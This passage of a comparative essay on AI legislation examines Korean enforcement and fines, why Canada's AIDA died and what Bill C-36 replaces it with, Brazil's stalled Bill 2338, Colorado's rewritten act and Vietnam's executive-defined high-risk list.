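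If we also assume that compliance costs the company 200 million won a year, the Korean fine alone would not make complying worthwhile even if the ministry caught every breach. In the EU, complying costs less than the expected fine once the chance of a maximum fine exceeds about 0.7% a year. More inspectors would therefore add little deterrence in South Korea unless the maximum fine rises.

This comparison makes the EU look stricter than it is. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the one small fine from Brazil's data protection authority was far below it. If European authorities fined this company a thousandth of what the law allows, the two columns would be the same. The current expected penalty for breaching these duties is zero in both places, because the EU duties haven't taken effect and South Korea isn't fining anyone.

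The fixed Korean maximum also treats small companies harshly, because a sum that is negligible for a large bank is noticeable for a start-up. The EU caps fines for small businesses at the lower of its two limits. A start-up with a turnover of 500 million won would face at most 15 million won in the EU, half the Korean maximum. The Korean limit is higher for any company with a turnover below 1 billion won.

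For breaches of the high-impact duties, the sum even overstates the Korean deterrent, because a company can ignore the duties until it receives an order, then obey and pay no fine. The order itself could cost the company far more than a fine. If the ranking software earns 10 billion won a year, an order that takes it off the market would cost about 27 million won a day, nearly as much as the maximum fine. An order could also alarm the company's customers, who would have their own reputations to consider. The ministry could therefore deter large companies with its existing powers, but only if it investigates and is willing to stop a product from being sold.

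### The argument over revising the Act

The ministry's case for guidance before punishment is fairly strong for the first year. Companies were asking basic questions, the notices weren't ready, and fines for misreading a vague rule would have led companies to hire lawyers but taught them little else. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, has praised the approach as a reference for other countries, according to *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례* (심, 2026). AWS sells AI services in South Korea, so its approval is not very surprising.

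The case is weaker if the government responds to every problem with more guidance. In August 2026 it issued voluntary national ethics principles for AI. *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) quotes Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, as saying there are "no sanctions for not following them". The government next plans to write case studies and checklists that companies can use to assess themselves.

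Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told ETNews that whether an effect is "significant" enough to make AI high-impact depends on the reader's point of view, so the test should be in a statute or a binding decree instead of a ministry notice. This would also make it easier for a company or a complainant to hold the ministry to the test. A statute could be too slow to keep up with AI, so a decree is a reasonable compromise, because it binds companies and the government can amend it without going back to the Assembly.

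Industry has made the most requests. On 29 October the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, sent the ministry 19 proposals. According to 박, the first is for lighter treatment of AI systems that a company builds for its own staff, including systems shared by companies in the same group, as long as they aren't high-impact. A bank's loan-scoring model would still be covered under that wording. The federation and Kang Ji-won, the lawyer who described the gap for in-house models, noticed the same ambiguity from opposite sides, and one clear definition could satisfy both.

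Some of the federation's other requests would bring the Act closer to the EU's. It wants separate duties for developers and for the companies that build services on their AI. It also wants a company that turns a general system into a high-impact one to take over responsibility for the risks, much as a deployer that changes a system's purpose does in the EU. These requests seem intended more to fix the Act than to weaken it, and they suggest that companies want some of the provisions that legislators left out when they borrowed the tier.

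The federation's proposal on disclosure is harder to judge. Companies must currently publish how they carry out their high-impact duties, but the federation says that much of this is confidential technical information, so little of it can be made public. It would instead require developers to give the information to the companies that use their AI, which developers now only have to make an effort to do. The supermarket would learn more about the ranking software, but rejected applicants and journalists would learn less. The ministry could require companies to publish the information and also require developers to share it with the companies that use their AI.

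Civil society groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, have criticised the Act since it passed for banning nothing and doing little for people affected by AI. The Act is weakest in dealing with harm after it happens. Any fine goes to the state, and there is no adequate procedure for compensating victims, as Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, argued at the November seminar that 김 covered. Jeong wants lawmakers to connect the Act to existing rules on damages and insurance, and companies to keep records that allow someone to reconstruct what an AI agent did before an accident. Jeong also warned against adding rules just because someone expects a problem, and asked for a study of the economic and social effects first.

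Legislators responded by introducing nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and control models that threaten national security. Another would make companies set limits on what an AI agent may do. Ahn Cheol-soo's bill would require developers to add machine-readable marks to AI content and service companies to add visible ones. Jeon Jong-deok of the small Progressive Party proposed adding AI that assigns work or manages staff to the high-impact list. This would close a gap in the Act by covering AI used on workers after they are hired, as the EU and Brazil already do.

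On 6 November, the government's national AI strategy committee adopted principles for all AI legislation (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Ministries should amend existing laws before writing new ones, and should prefer clarifying companies' obligations to adding more. The committee made an exception for misuse that actually endangers people's lives, safety or basic rights and that existing law can't address. Its concern about consistency is understandable, since legislators had proposed 477 laws or amendments mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. Under these principles, Sun's proposal and most of the federation's have a good chance. Jeon's has a worse chance because it adds duties, unless someone can show that software is already harming workers in ways that labour law doesn't address.

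The ministry has at least included critics in the revision process. Since March, a study group of 50 people, with separate panels for scholars, industry and civil society, has discussed revisions, and in September a smaller group began turning the study group's conclusions into draft articles. 이 reports that the drafters may offer two versions of an article where the panels disagree sharply. This would leave a useful record of who asked for which change, though someone would still have to choose between the versions. The ministry planned to pursue the revision in the last quarter of 2026.

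The ministry is also rewriting its guidelines on high-impact AI. The newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported in September that the ministry aimed to publish them in January 2027, and by the end of June at the latest. January is also the earliest the grace period could end. If the guidelines are delayed until June, the ministry, which has so far shown no eagerness to impose fines, will have to choose between extending the grace period and fining companies under criteria it is about to replace.

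## Whether the bill becomes law: Canada and Brazil

Canada and Brazil have not enacted their AI bills, while South Korea has a law that its science ministry is slow to enforce. Canada's government introduced its bill in June 2022, two and a half years before South Korea's parliament voted on its own, but it never became law. Brazil's Senate passed its bill on 10 December 2024, sixteen days before the Korean vote, and the Chamber of Deputies still hasn't voted on it.

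### A tier without a list

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was the third part of a Canadian bill, C-27. According to Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36*, the first part would have rewritten the privacy law for businesses, and the second would have created a tribunal for privacy cases.

AIDA required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, but left the cabinet to define the term later by regulation. The government chose this approach because a cabinet can update a regulation much faster than Parliament can amend a statute. But MPs had to vote on the duties without knowing which companies would have to meet them. In its 2023 companion document, the government said it expected to need about two years after the bill passed to consult on and write the regulations.

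The industry minister would have been responsible for enforcement. Mondaq's article on the lessons of the bill argues that making the AI commissioner a civil servant who reported to that minister undermined the office's independence and credibility. The commissioner would have had only the powers the minister chose to delegate. The industry minister would have had the same conflict of interest as South Korea's science ministry.

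The article instead recommends an independent officer of Parliament, and gives the Privacy Commissioner and the Competition Commissioner as models. The Competition Commissioner is a poor example for its argument, because the cabinet appoints the commissioner and the bureau belongs to the industry minister's portfolio, yet the bureau regularly takes large companies to court. It can do so because a statute gives the commissioner investigative powers that don't depend on the minister's goodwill. AIDA's commissioner would have lacked both such powers and a separate office.

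In November 2023, 17 months after the bill was introduced, the industry minister proposed amendments that would have supplied the missing list of high-impact systems. They would also have divided duties between the companies that develop a system and those that run it, added rules for general-purpose AI, and spelled out the commissioner's role. Most of these changes would have brought the bill closer to the EU's draft.

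Even then, critics doubted that the bill would fit with other countries' laws. Mondaq's article objects that the bill treated general-purpose generative systems as automatically high-risk, which the EU doesn't do, and covered basic research. It calls for a law close enough to the EU's that each side could recognise the other's compliance checks. That is a sensible reason for a country that sells software abroad to borrow the EU's rules, but similar wording would have helped Canadian companies little unless the EU had also agreed to recognise Canadian assessments.

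### What Ottawa can regulate

Canada's Parliament has a power over trade and commerce that resembles the single-market power behind the EU's AI Act, but the courts read it narrowly. In 2011, for example, the Supreme Court held that this power did not let Parliament take over the day-to-day regulation of securities. Provinces control most employment, health care and education, areas that include several uses on the EU's high-risk list.

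AIDA's drafters tried to stay within federal powers by regulating AI in international and interprovincial trade. Mondaq's article argues that writing those words into a bill doesn't create federal power, and cites the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on the federal Impact Assessment Act as a warning. It says Ottawa has no jurisdiction, for example, over a professor doing basic AI research at a Canadian university. It suggests that the federal government and the provinces draft rules together through the Uniform Law Conference of Canada, which already writes model laws for them.

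A bank is a fairly easy case, because banking is under federal jurisdiction. The supermarket that buys applicant-ranking software is harder. Ottawa could probably regulate a developer that sells the software across provincial borders, but the supermarket's hiring is mostly a provincial matter. A federal law might therefore have covered the developer's duties but not the deployer's, which a province would have had to legislate. Ontario has since done a small part of this. Since January 2026, it has required employers with 25 or more employees to disclose in public job advertisements any use of AI to screen applicants.

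No court considered AIDA, so nobody knows how much of it would have survived a constitutional challenge. That doubt made the bill riskier to pass but didn't stop it.

### Three explanations for its death

When MPs debated C-27 in November 2022, the opposition parties agreed with it in principle but wanted a thorough committee study, according to Walsh, a lawyer at Gowling WLG. Later that month the Speaker ruled that the two privacy parts were closely related but that "this is not true of part 3", the AI part, and so let MPs vote on it separately (openparliament.ca, 2022). openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* shows that the bill passed both votes held on 24 April 2023.

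But the Speaker had divided only the vote, so C-27 remained a single bill and the Commons industry committee had to study all of it. The committee began its detailed work with the privacy clauses, stalled on the proposed tribunal, and never reached the AI clauses. In the autumn of 2024 a dispute over government documents blocked nearly all business in the House. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed every unfinished government bill, including C-27.

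Accident explains when the bill died, but may not fully explain why. Its privacy parts died on the same day, although the government had been consulting on privacy reform since 2018. An earlier privacy bill, C-11, contained no AI act and still died when the government called an election in August 2021, so a Canadian digital bill could fail without AIDA in it.

But C-27 had been before Parliament for almost 31 months, during which Parliament passed many other bills. The reason the bill was still in committee matters more than bad luck in the last few weeks.

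Poor drafting partly explains why AIDA stalled. The minister had to rewrite its central term, and MPs and witnesses spent much of autumn 2023 discussing a text they knew would change. But the committee then had the amendments for more than a year without voting on them. During that year, the dispute over the privacy tribunal delayed AIDA more than anything in AIDA itself did.

Thin consultation probably made the drafting worse. Mondaq's article reports that AIDA surprised many people and that no significant consultation with industry or civil society preceded it. The government held many meetings afterwards, but by then it was defending a bill it had already written. Early consultation might have shown that companies and rights groups both wanted the list in the statute. It would not have guaranteed a law, though, since Brazil consulted widely before introducing its bill and has no law either.

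The government's later decisions make AIDA's failure look less like an accident. The Liberals stayed in power after the April 2025 election, so they could have reintroduced both halves of C-27. In June 2026 they brought back privacy reform but left out AIDA. This doesn't prove that they thought AIDA was badly drafted. Canada had a new prime minister, Mark Carney, and its first minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, who said soon after taking office that the government would put less emphasis on regulation and more on economic benefits. The US government had also become hostile to foreign digital rules.

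The accident determined when the bill died, but the bill was still vulnerable then because its drafting was unfinished and it was bundled with privacy legislation. The government made a separate decision not to revive it, and a different government might have revived it.

### What Canada is trying instead

Carney launched a national strategy called *AI for All* on 4 June 2026. On 15 June, Solomon introduced Bill C-36, which the Government of Canada (2026) describes as a key element of the strategy. The bill is a privacy law, and one section gives people rights over automated decisions. It has no high-impact tier, and Gowling WLG notes that it doesn't include a standalone AI statute.

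The section applies when a system makes a prediction, recommendation or decision about someone that could have "a legal or similarly significant effect". If the person asks, the organisation must explain what type of personal information it used, where the information came from, and the main factors behind the result. The person can also make their case in writing to an employee who can review the decision.

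Suppose the bank from earlier sections rejects a loan applicant after a loan officer has read the model's score. The rule still applies even though a person made the decision, because the score is a prediction about the applicant. The EU's and Brazil's data protection laws can miss this case because they cover decisions made "solely" by automated means. The applicant may learn that the model counted two late payments, and can write to the bank that one of them was the bank's own mistake.

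| | AIDA, as tabled in 2022 | Bill C-36, as introduced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | A "high-impact" system, which the cabinet would define | A prediction, recommendation or decision with a legal or similarly significant effect |
| What the company must do about the model | Assess its risks, reduce them and monitor the result | The section on automated decisions requires explanations, not testing |
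| What a rejected loan applicant gets | No individual rights | An explanation, and a chance to put their case to an employee |
| Who enforces it | The industry minister, with a commissioner from the ministry | A commission whose five members the cabinet appoints |
| Highest maximum fine | C$25 million or 5% of global revenue | The same |

AIDA would have required the bank to supervise its model, while C-36 requires it to review individual decisions. C-36 is probably better for a rejected applicant with a wrong figure in the file, but probably worse for a thousand applicants whom a biased model rejects, because few of them will ask for an explanation and none of them can see the pattern. An individual can sue for damages only after the regulator or a court process has established a breach.

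C-36 may not protect the job applicant at the supermarket. Canada's current privacy law covers job applicants only at federally regulated employers, such as banks and airlines. If C-36 keeps that limit, most people rejected by hiring software will depend on provincial law.

C-36 also looks borrowed, but from data protection law rather than the AI Act. Its phrase about legal or similarly significant effects is the GDPR's, and Gowling WLG points out that this threshold is higher than the "significant impact" standard in the earlier bills. The right to address an employee who can review the decision closely resembles a rule that Quebec has applied since 2023 to fully automated decisions. Canada's government has therefore dropped a category from the AI Act and taken a test from the GDPR, and Canadian regulators have 25 years of practice in data protection. Berkowitz and colleagues would call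 that familiarity, and would expect people to use the law more because of it.

Other details will depend on the regulator. The Logic reports that the existing Privacy Commissioner would keep overseeing the public sector, while a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would handle all private-sector investigations. One of its members, the Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, would investigate complaints and propose penalties. The full commission could review those decisions, and appeals would go to the Federal Court. In September, Solomon again promised a regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*).

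The main objection is the one critics made to AIDA. OpenMedia's campaign page *Fix Bill C-36* objects that the commission would report to the minister whose job includes attracting AI investors to Canada. In Law Bytes' *Episode 275*, David Loukidelis, a former privacy commissioner of British Columbia, says it is unnecessarily risky to take enforcement away from the federal Privacy Commissioner. The bill also requires the regulator to weigh economic growth, competition and innovation when it uses its powers.

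These critics have a point about independence, but C-36's regulator is still a clear improvement on AIDA's. It would be a separate body with its own powers, including binding orders and penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue. The government's argument for merging the roles is also reasonable, since age checks on social media, for instance, raise both safety and privacy questions. But the commission has no members or office, while the Privacy Commissioner already has staff.

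C-36 can't be enforced until Parliament also passes C-34, which would create the commission responsible for enforcing it. C-34 would also ban social media accounts for under-16s and regulate AI chatbots. The government combined unrelated subjects in C-27, but this time it has split the creation of a single regulator and its duties across two bills. If C-34 fails, C-36 will need a new enforcer.

Of the two bills, C-34 is further along. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026), a commentary by a University of Ottawa law professor, reports that the Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026) describes his testimony on 1 December, when the hearings were still going on. A Conservative MP told the House that, by the government's own estimates, the commission would need 12 to 18 months or more before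 it could make rules. Geist also criticises the government for leaving dozens of important questions in C-34 to future regulations. One government MP defended this by claiming that a complete bill would run to 1,500 pages. AIDA's drafters also left important questions to future regulations.

C-36 has moved more slowly. In late August the bill's official record, Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), listed it at second reading in the Commons with no debate yet. Geist (2026), in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*, still counted privacy reform among the bills before Parliament in late October. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reports that Geist expects the bill, if it passes, to take effect only around 2030. That would be eight years after the government tabled AIDA.

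### How Brazil's bill reached the Senate floor

Brazil began with a much lighter bill, which consisted mostly of principles. A deputy introduced it in 2020, and the Chamber of Deputies passed it in September 2021. Senators thought it was too thin, and in early 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a commission of 18 jurists. The judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva was its chair, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, the member who drafts the report.

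The commission held public hearings, took written submissions and studied foreign laws, including the EU's draft. In December 2022 it delivered a report of more than 900 pages that included a draft bill. This process was about as close as a legislature can come to the informed choice Berkowitz and colleagues describe. Pacheco introduced the draft as Bill 2338 in May 2023.

A temporary Senate committee then rewrote the bill over about 16 months. Its rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, belongs to the Liberal Party, the main opposition party, so the bill was harder to dismiss as a government project. The committee postponed its vote several times in mid-2024 under pressure from industry. It approved the text on 5 December, and the full Senate passed it five days later.

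Companies gained several changes on the way. Senators made a company's initial risk assessment voluntary, dropped credit scoring by name and took social media algorithms off the high-risk list. Two other changes have had less attention and may matter more:

- The 2023 bill made providers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable for the damage they caused, so a victim would not have had to prove fault. The Senate's text leaves liability to Brazil's consumer and civil codes. Bank customers lose little by this, because the consumer code already makes companies strictly liable for defective services. A job applicant isn't the employer's consumer, and would usually have a harder case.
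- The 2023 bill gave people the right to contest a decision that significantly affected them, whatever tier the system was in. The Senate's text gives the rights to an explanation, a challenge and a human review only to people affected by high-risk systems.

The second change causes a problem because the assessment is voluntary. If a company never classifies its software, a rejected applicant who wants a review must first argue that the software is high-risk, and the company holds most of the evidence. The original version based review on the effect of the decision, as Canada's C-36 does, so the applicant would not have had to make that argument.

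Senators also added a chapter on copyright that would require developers to disclose the protected works they used in training and, in many cases, pay for them. The chapter has little to do with risk tiers, but it won the bill support from musicians, writers and news publishers, who are good at getting politicians' attention. AIDA never had supporters like these, since almost everyone who cared about it wanted to change it.

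### A regulator that Congress can't create alone

The Senate's plan leaves each sector's regulator in charge of AI in its own field, with the data protection authority, the ANPD, as coordinator. The central bank would supervise the bank's scoring model, and the health regulator would supervise AI that reads scans. The ANPD would supervise AI in fields that have no regulator, which probably includes the applicant-ranking software. It would also issue general rules, represent Brazil abroad and try to keep the other regulators consistent. Fines could reach R$50 million per infraction, or 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil.

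An advantage of the plan is that the central bank already inspects banks and understands credit. But two regulators could interpret the same words differently, and the coordinator may find it hard to correct an institution as powerful as the central bank. The ANPD itself would oversee the fields that no other regulator covers, which are likely to be the least familiar. That is a lot of work for an authority that had 157 civil servants in 2025.

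The bill also has a constitutional problem, because a senator wrote it and Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose laws that create or reorganise federal bodies. The Supreme Court strikes down laws that break this rule, and it has held that the president's signature doesn't repair the defect. A company facing a fine could therefore have argued that the ANPD had no valid power to impose it.

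The data protection law that Congress passed in 2018 had the same defect, so President Temer vetoed the articles that created the authority, then created it by executive order that December. This time President Lula's government acted before the AI bill passed. In December 2025 it sent Congress a separate bill to set up the national system of AI governance, with the ANPD as coordinator. If deputies take that part of the law from the president's bill, the defect should disappear.

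The second bill came a year after the Senate's vote, which is a little surprising because lawyers had known about the rule throughout. It also gave the Chamber another text to reconcile. But a country that borrows a regulatory system must follow its own rules on who may create a regulator. A comparison with the AI Act wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the EU could simply tell its member states to name their authorities.

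### The argument in the Chamber

The deputies gave the bill to a special committee with Aguinaldo Ribeiro, of the centre-right Progressives, as rapporteur. By June 2026 Ribeiro's report still wasn't finished. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reports that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week, partly for that reason and partly because other priority bills were blocking the agenda and the Chamber wanted to talk to the Senate first.

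Motta wants a deal because the Senate has the final say on any changes deputies make. If they amend the bill, it goes back to the Senate, which can accept the changes or restore its own wording. Senators could therefore quickly undo a compromise that took deputies months to reach.

The groups that have lobbied the Chamber disagree about different parts of the text, so a compromise is harder to find than if they disagreed only about how strict the bill should be.

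Industry groups, including the National Confederation of Industry, want the law to regulate risky uses and leave the development of AI mostly alone. They argue that the high-risk category is too open-ended and that Brazilian companies would carry costs their foreign competitors don't. The first complaint is fair, since regulators can add to the category. The complaint about costs is weaker for the high-risk rules, because they apply to anyone who offers a system in Brazil. It is strongest against the copyright chapter, because a large American company can train its model abroad and dispute whether Brazilian law applies, which a start-up in Recife can't do.

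Creators answer that the models compete with the people whose work trained them, and that voluntary licensing has paid them almost nothing. They want the chapter to stay as it is. Many would rather go another year without a law than accept one that omits it, which gives them some power to block the rest of the bill.

Rights groups, such as the coalition Direitos na Rede, supported the Senate's vote without much enthusiasm. They object to the exceptions that let police use facial recognition in public, and to the removal of social media algorithms from the bill. But they regard the Senate's version as a minimum, and reopening the text to fix these points would also let industry contest the rest, so they may lose more than they gain.

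Opposition deputies, mostly on the right, say the bill would let the state control speech and that Brazil is regulating an industry it hardly has. The first objection became much weaker when senators removed social media algorithms from the high-risk list. The second is a real disagreement about timing. It applies better to companies that build models than to a bank that uses one to refuse loans, because an applicant refused by software has the same problem wherever the software was built.

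Most of these disputes fit Kahn-Freund's theory. They are about who pays, who classifies and who can sue, while hardly anyone objects to logging or technical documentation. The copyright dispute fits less well, because the Senate added that clause itself rather than borrowing it.

Brazil then held elections in October. PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reported in August that Ribeiro was keeping the bill on the agenda during the campaign, but by early November the Chamber still hadn't voted. A new Chamber takes office in February 2027. The special committee will dissolve with the old one, so another rapporteur may have to start from Ribeiro's draft. The bill will survive because the Chamber's rules exempt Senate bills from shelving, whereas a similar delay in Canada would have killed it.

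Parts of the bill may also become law through other bills. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that in June the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers, which would require transparency, human review of automated decisions, and audits for discrimination. Senado Notícias lists another on how public bodies govern their use of AI. If these pass first, Brazil could end up with many of the original bill's duties but without its risk tiers.

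### The idea and the bill

Colorado's legislature has already made a choice of that kind. It postponed its 2024 act on high-risk AI and then, on 14 May 2026, repealed and replaced it before it took effect, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The replacement starts on 1 January 2027 and covers automated technology that materially influences an important decision, for example on a job, a loan, housing or health care. Banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers the data behind a refusal and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). Customers can also ask for a meaningful human review, but they can't sue under the act, and until 2030 most companies will get 60 days to fix a breach. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes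 this as a shift of focus from the technology to its outcomes, which fairly describes what a rejected applicant gets. In the autumn, the attorney general was still drafting rules on how much influence is "material", the same question that troubled Korean banks. Enforcement is on hold for now because the AI company xAI sued in April over the old law, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

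Of the three cases, Colorado's is the best evidence against the borrowed idea, because legislators reconsidered the high-risk category and replaced it when they could have kept it. But they kept much of the list of important decisions, and they acted under pressure from companies and before anyone had applied the old act to any system. They rejected the tier because of its expected cost, without any experience of its actual cost or benefit.

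Canada's Bill C-27 failed before its AI part, AIDA, was rejected. MPs passed that part in a separate vote at second reading, and no later vote went against it. The government dropped AIDA only afterwards, when it chose to revive the other half of the bill. Researchers who count AIDA as a rejected transplant would be right about the outcome, but they would date the rejection about 17 months too early and probably blame the wrong people.

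Brazil's bill hasn't failed in either sense. One of the two chambers has accepted the high-risk tier, and most of the delay concerns copyright, the regulator's legal basis and bargaining between the chambers. The text that the Chamber finally votes on should make it clearer whether deputies object to the tier itself. They will have rejected the idea if they remove the tier and keep the rest, but if they keep it and can't agree on who pays musicians, a later bill could still use it.

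## Laws that leave the details to the executive: Vietnam and Peru

Vietnam's government drafted its AI law in three months, according to *Vietnam’s New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* (Le, 2026). The National Assembly passed it on 10 December 2025, along with 33 other laws, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Legislators in Canada and Brazil, by contrast, have argued over their AI bills for years.

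Legislators could move that fast partly because they left most of the details to the prime minister and the ministries. Peru's Congress had done much the same in 2023 with an even shorter statute. A risk tier that officials define later could restrain both companies and government agencies, or it could mainly give officials a new power over everyone else. That depends on what they put in the tier and whether a court or an independent regulator can overrule them.

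### Vietnam's tiers and who applies them

Le names the EU's AI Act as a model for the law. An official from an institute under the science ministry also compared it with South Korea's law, which he considered less safe, and with Japan's approach to promoting AI. So the drafters had considered alternatives, but only briefly. BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, complained that it had too little time to study the text.

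Vietnam's law sorts AI systems into three risk tiers, according to the English translation in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). High-risk systems are those that could significantly harm life, health, people's legitimate rights or national security. Medium-risk systems are those that could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI, and all other systems are low-risk.

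A separate article lists prohibited acts, such as using AI to infringe someone's legitimate rights, exploiting children or other vulnerable people, and creating falsified content that could seriously harm national security or public order.

An earlier draft had a fourth tier of "unacceptable" systems. Judging by the newspaper VietNamNet's account, this tier covered nearly the same things as the final law's prohibitions, so dropping it changed little. Legislators cut more from the enforcement provisions. The final law omits the draft's fines of up to 2% of a company's annual revenue in severe cases. It also omits the power to inspect and intervene alongside the ministry, which the draft, as Baker McKenzie described it, gave to a National AI Commission.

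Providers classify their own systems. Before anyone uses a medium- or high-risk system, the provider must prepare a dossier and notify Vietnam's science ministry. The notice goes through an online portal that automatically returns an identification code and a confirmation, according to *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins' summary of Decree 142, which the government issued on 30 April to fill in the law. No official has to read the notice before the system goes into use, but the provider is legally responsible for its accuracy, as Nam Dương explains in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* Inspectors can later order the provider to reclassify the system, or suspend it.

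A high-risk system must also pass a conformity assessment. The prime minister decides which systems are high-risk and which of those need certification from an outside body. Providers may assess the other high-risk systems themselves.

### The prime minister's list

A deputy prime minister signed the first list, Decision 33, on 30 June 2026, and it took effect on 15 August. It names 46 kinds of system in six sectors. The counts and examples below come from Vietnam Briefing, a business publication, and Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026).

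| Sector | Kinds of system | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | Advanced self-driving, railway signals, air traffic management |
| Ethnic and religious affairs | 7 | Ranking applications for benefits, allocating public money, classifying people by ethnicity or religion |
| Education | 3 | Grading or ranking learners, monitoring them with biometric data |
| Health care | 2 | Surgical robots that adjust treatment without staff confirming each change |
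| Banking | 2 | Large payments or lending decisions that no employee approves |
| Court proceedings | 1 | Large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases |

The law defines high-risk very broadly, but the high-risk duties apply only to systems on a narrow list, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Employment is not among the list's six sectors, so the duties do not apply to the applicant-ranking software, which is in the strict tier in the EU and South Korea and under Brazil's bill and Canada's amended one. A researcher who compared only the statutes would probably have concluded that the duties applied in Vietnam, because software that unfairly rejects thousands of applicants could easily meet the statutory definition.

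Many entries apply only if nobody meaningfully reviews what the system produces. The bank's credit-scoring model, for example, is not listed if a loan officer independently approves each loan. Under the EU's draft guidelines, by contrast, human involvement does not affect whether a use is listed. Vietnam's approach encourages organisations to keep a person in the process, which may be what the government wanted, but it also encourages them to add someone who approves everything. An inspector would then have to decide whether the review was real before knowing whether the high-risk duties applied.

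Decree 142 narrows the tiers further by allowing some internal-use systems to fall outside the upper two, although the statute had seemed to avoid South Korea's problem with in-house models. The effect of this change depends on how the ministry interprets "internal use", and the legislature had no vote on it.

The prime minister can also expand the list. A policy adviser told Le that the government plans to update the high-risk criteria every year, and provincial governments can propose additions. Unlike the European Commission, which must stay within eight fixed areas, the prime minister is limited only by the statute's general definition, so a later list could cover hiring, chatbots or news recommendation without another vote in the National Assembly.

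### Seventeen delegations

The legal analyst Vy Ngo Nguyen Thao found in MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam’s AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* that 17 of the law's 35 provisions leave details to the government. The translated text supports that count, with a total of 17 or 18 depending on whether an article that requires ministries to write rules for their own sectors is included. Neither total includes three articles under which the prime minister or a minister will issue a national strategy, a training programme and an ethics framework.

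The number alone overstates the problem, because nearly half of these provisions concern support for industry, such as computing infrastructure, a development fund and the definition of a business cluster. Those details have little effect on people's rights. Delegation matters more in the chapter on risk tiers, where six of the seven articles leave details to the executive, including how to classify a system and what a high-risk provider must do.

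Vy argues that Vietnam borrowed the EU Act's structure and vocabulary without all of the institutions behind it. The EU has standards committees, assessors, national authorities and courts, while Vietnam relies mainly on one ministry. In June, Tilleke & Gibbins still listed guidance on conducting conformity assessments as missing. The EU's own standards are also late, so the two systems differ more in who will eventually supply the details than in whether those details exist today.

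In Vy's more favourable reading, this suits a developing economy because companies can move quickly from development to use and the state doesn't have to pay for an elaborate system of checks. Several provisions support this reading. Providers generally don't have to hand over source code, and a company that has already written a data protection assessment can reuse it. Small companies are entitled to free templates and help with the cost of assessments.

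But Vy overstates the savings by contrasting Vietnam's self-classification with third-party assessment in the EU. Most EU providers of listed systems will also assess their own systems, and Vietnam requires outside certification for some of the systems on its list. Companies in Vietnam save money mainly because that list is short. A country could get the same saving by copying the EU's procedures and shortening the list, without giving the executive so much discretion.

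Delegation also causes problems for companies. Providers had duties from March, but no decree explained them until May, and no list of high-risk systems came out until the end of June. Local technology firms told Le that they feared delays and paperwork, and foreign industry groups asked for more time.

Vy also offers a less favourable reading, in which phrases such as infringing "legitimate rights and interests" are so general that officials can apply them at their discretion to almost anything, especially together with Vietnam's cybersecurity and national security laws. Le quotes two lawyers, Thu Minh Le and Alex Do, who say the broad wording is intentional and "grants local authorities extensive enforcement powers".

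This criticism is much stronger for the prohibitions than for the high-risk tier. The high-risk tier has a published list, and the ministry can't demand a conformity assessment for a system that isn't currently on it. The prohibitions have no such list, so someone who posts an AI-made satirical video of a minister can't look up whether it is "capable of causing serious harm" to public order, and the person who decides may work for that minister.

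### The record so far

The official portal opened on 28 August 2026, almost six months after the law took effect. Until then, providers had a legal duty to notify the ministry but no working portal for doing so. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026), an article in the government's online newspaper, says the portal will publish assessment results and any penalties for violations. If the ministry publishes these consistently, Vietnam will have better public records on enforcement than South Korea.

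Press coverage up to early December mentions no system that has passed or failed an assessment and no company that the authorities have punished for breaching a high-risk duty. That is weak evidence of lax enforcement, because the deadlines haven't arrived:

- Systems in health care, education and finance that were already running when the list took effect have until 1 September 2027.
- Other existing systems have until 1 March 2027.
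- New systems also have until 1 March 2027, if they start within six months of the list taking effect.

During this period the authorities can still suspend a system that they think could cause serious harm, so their power to stop a system started before companies' high-risk duties did. This is sensible if a self-driving bus turns out to be dangerous. But companies don't yet have an assessment they could cite against an unjustified suspension, so for now their protection depends on the officials' judgement.

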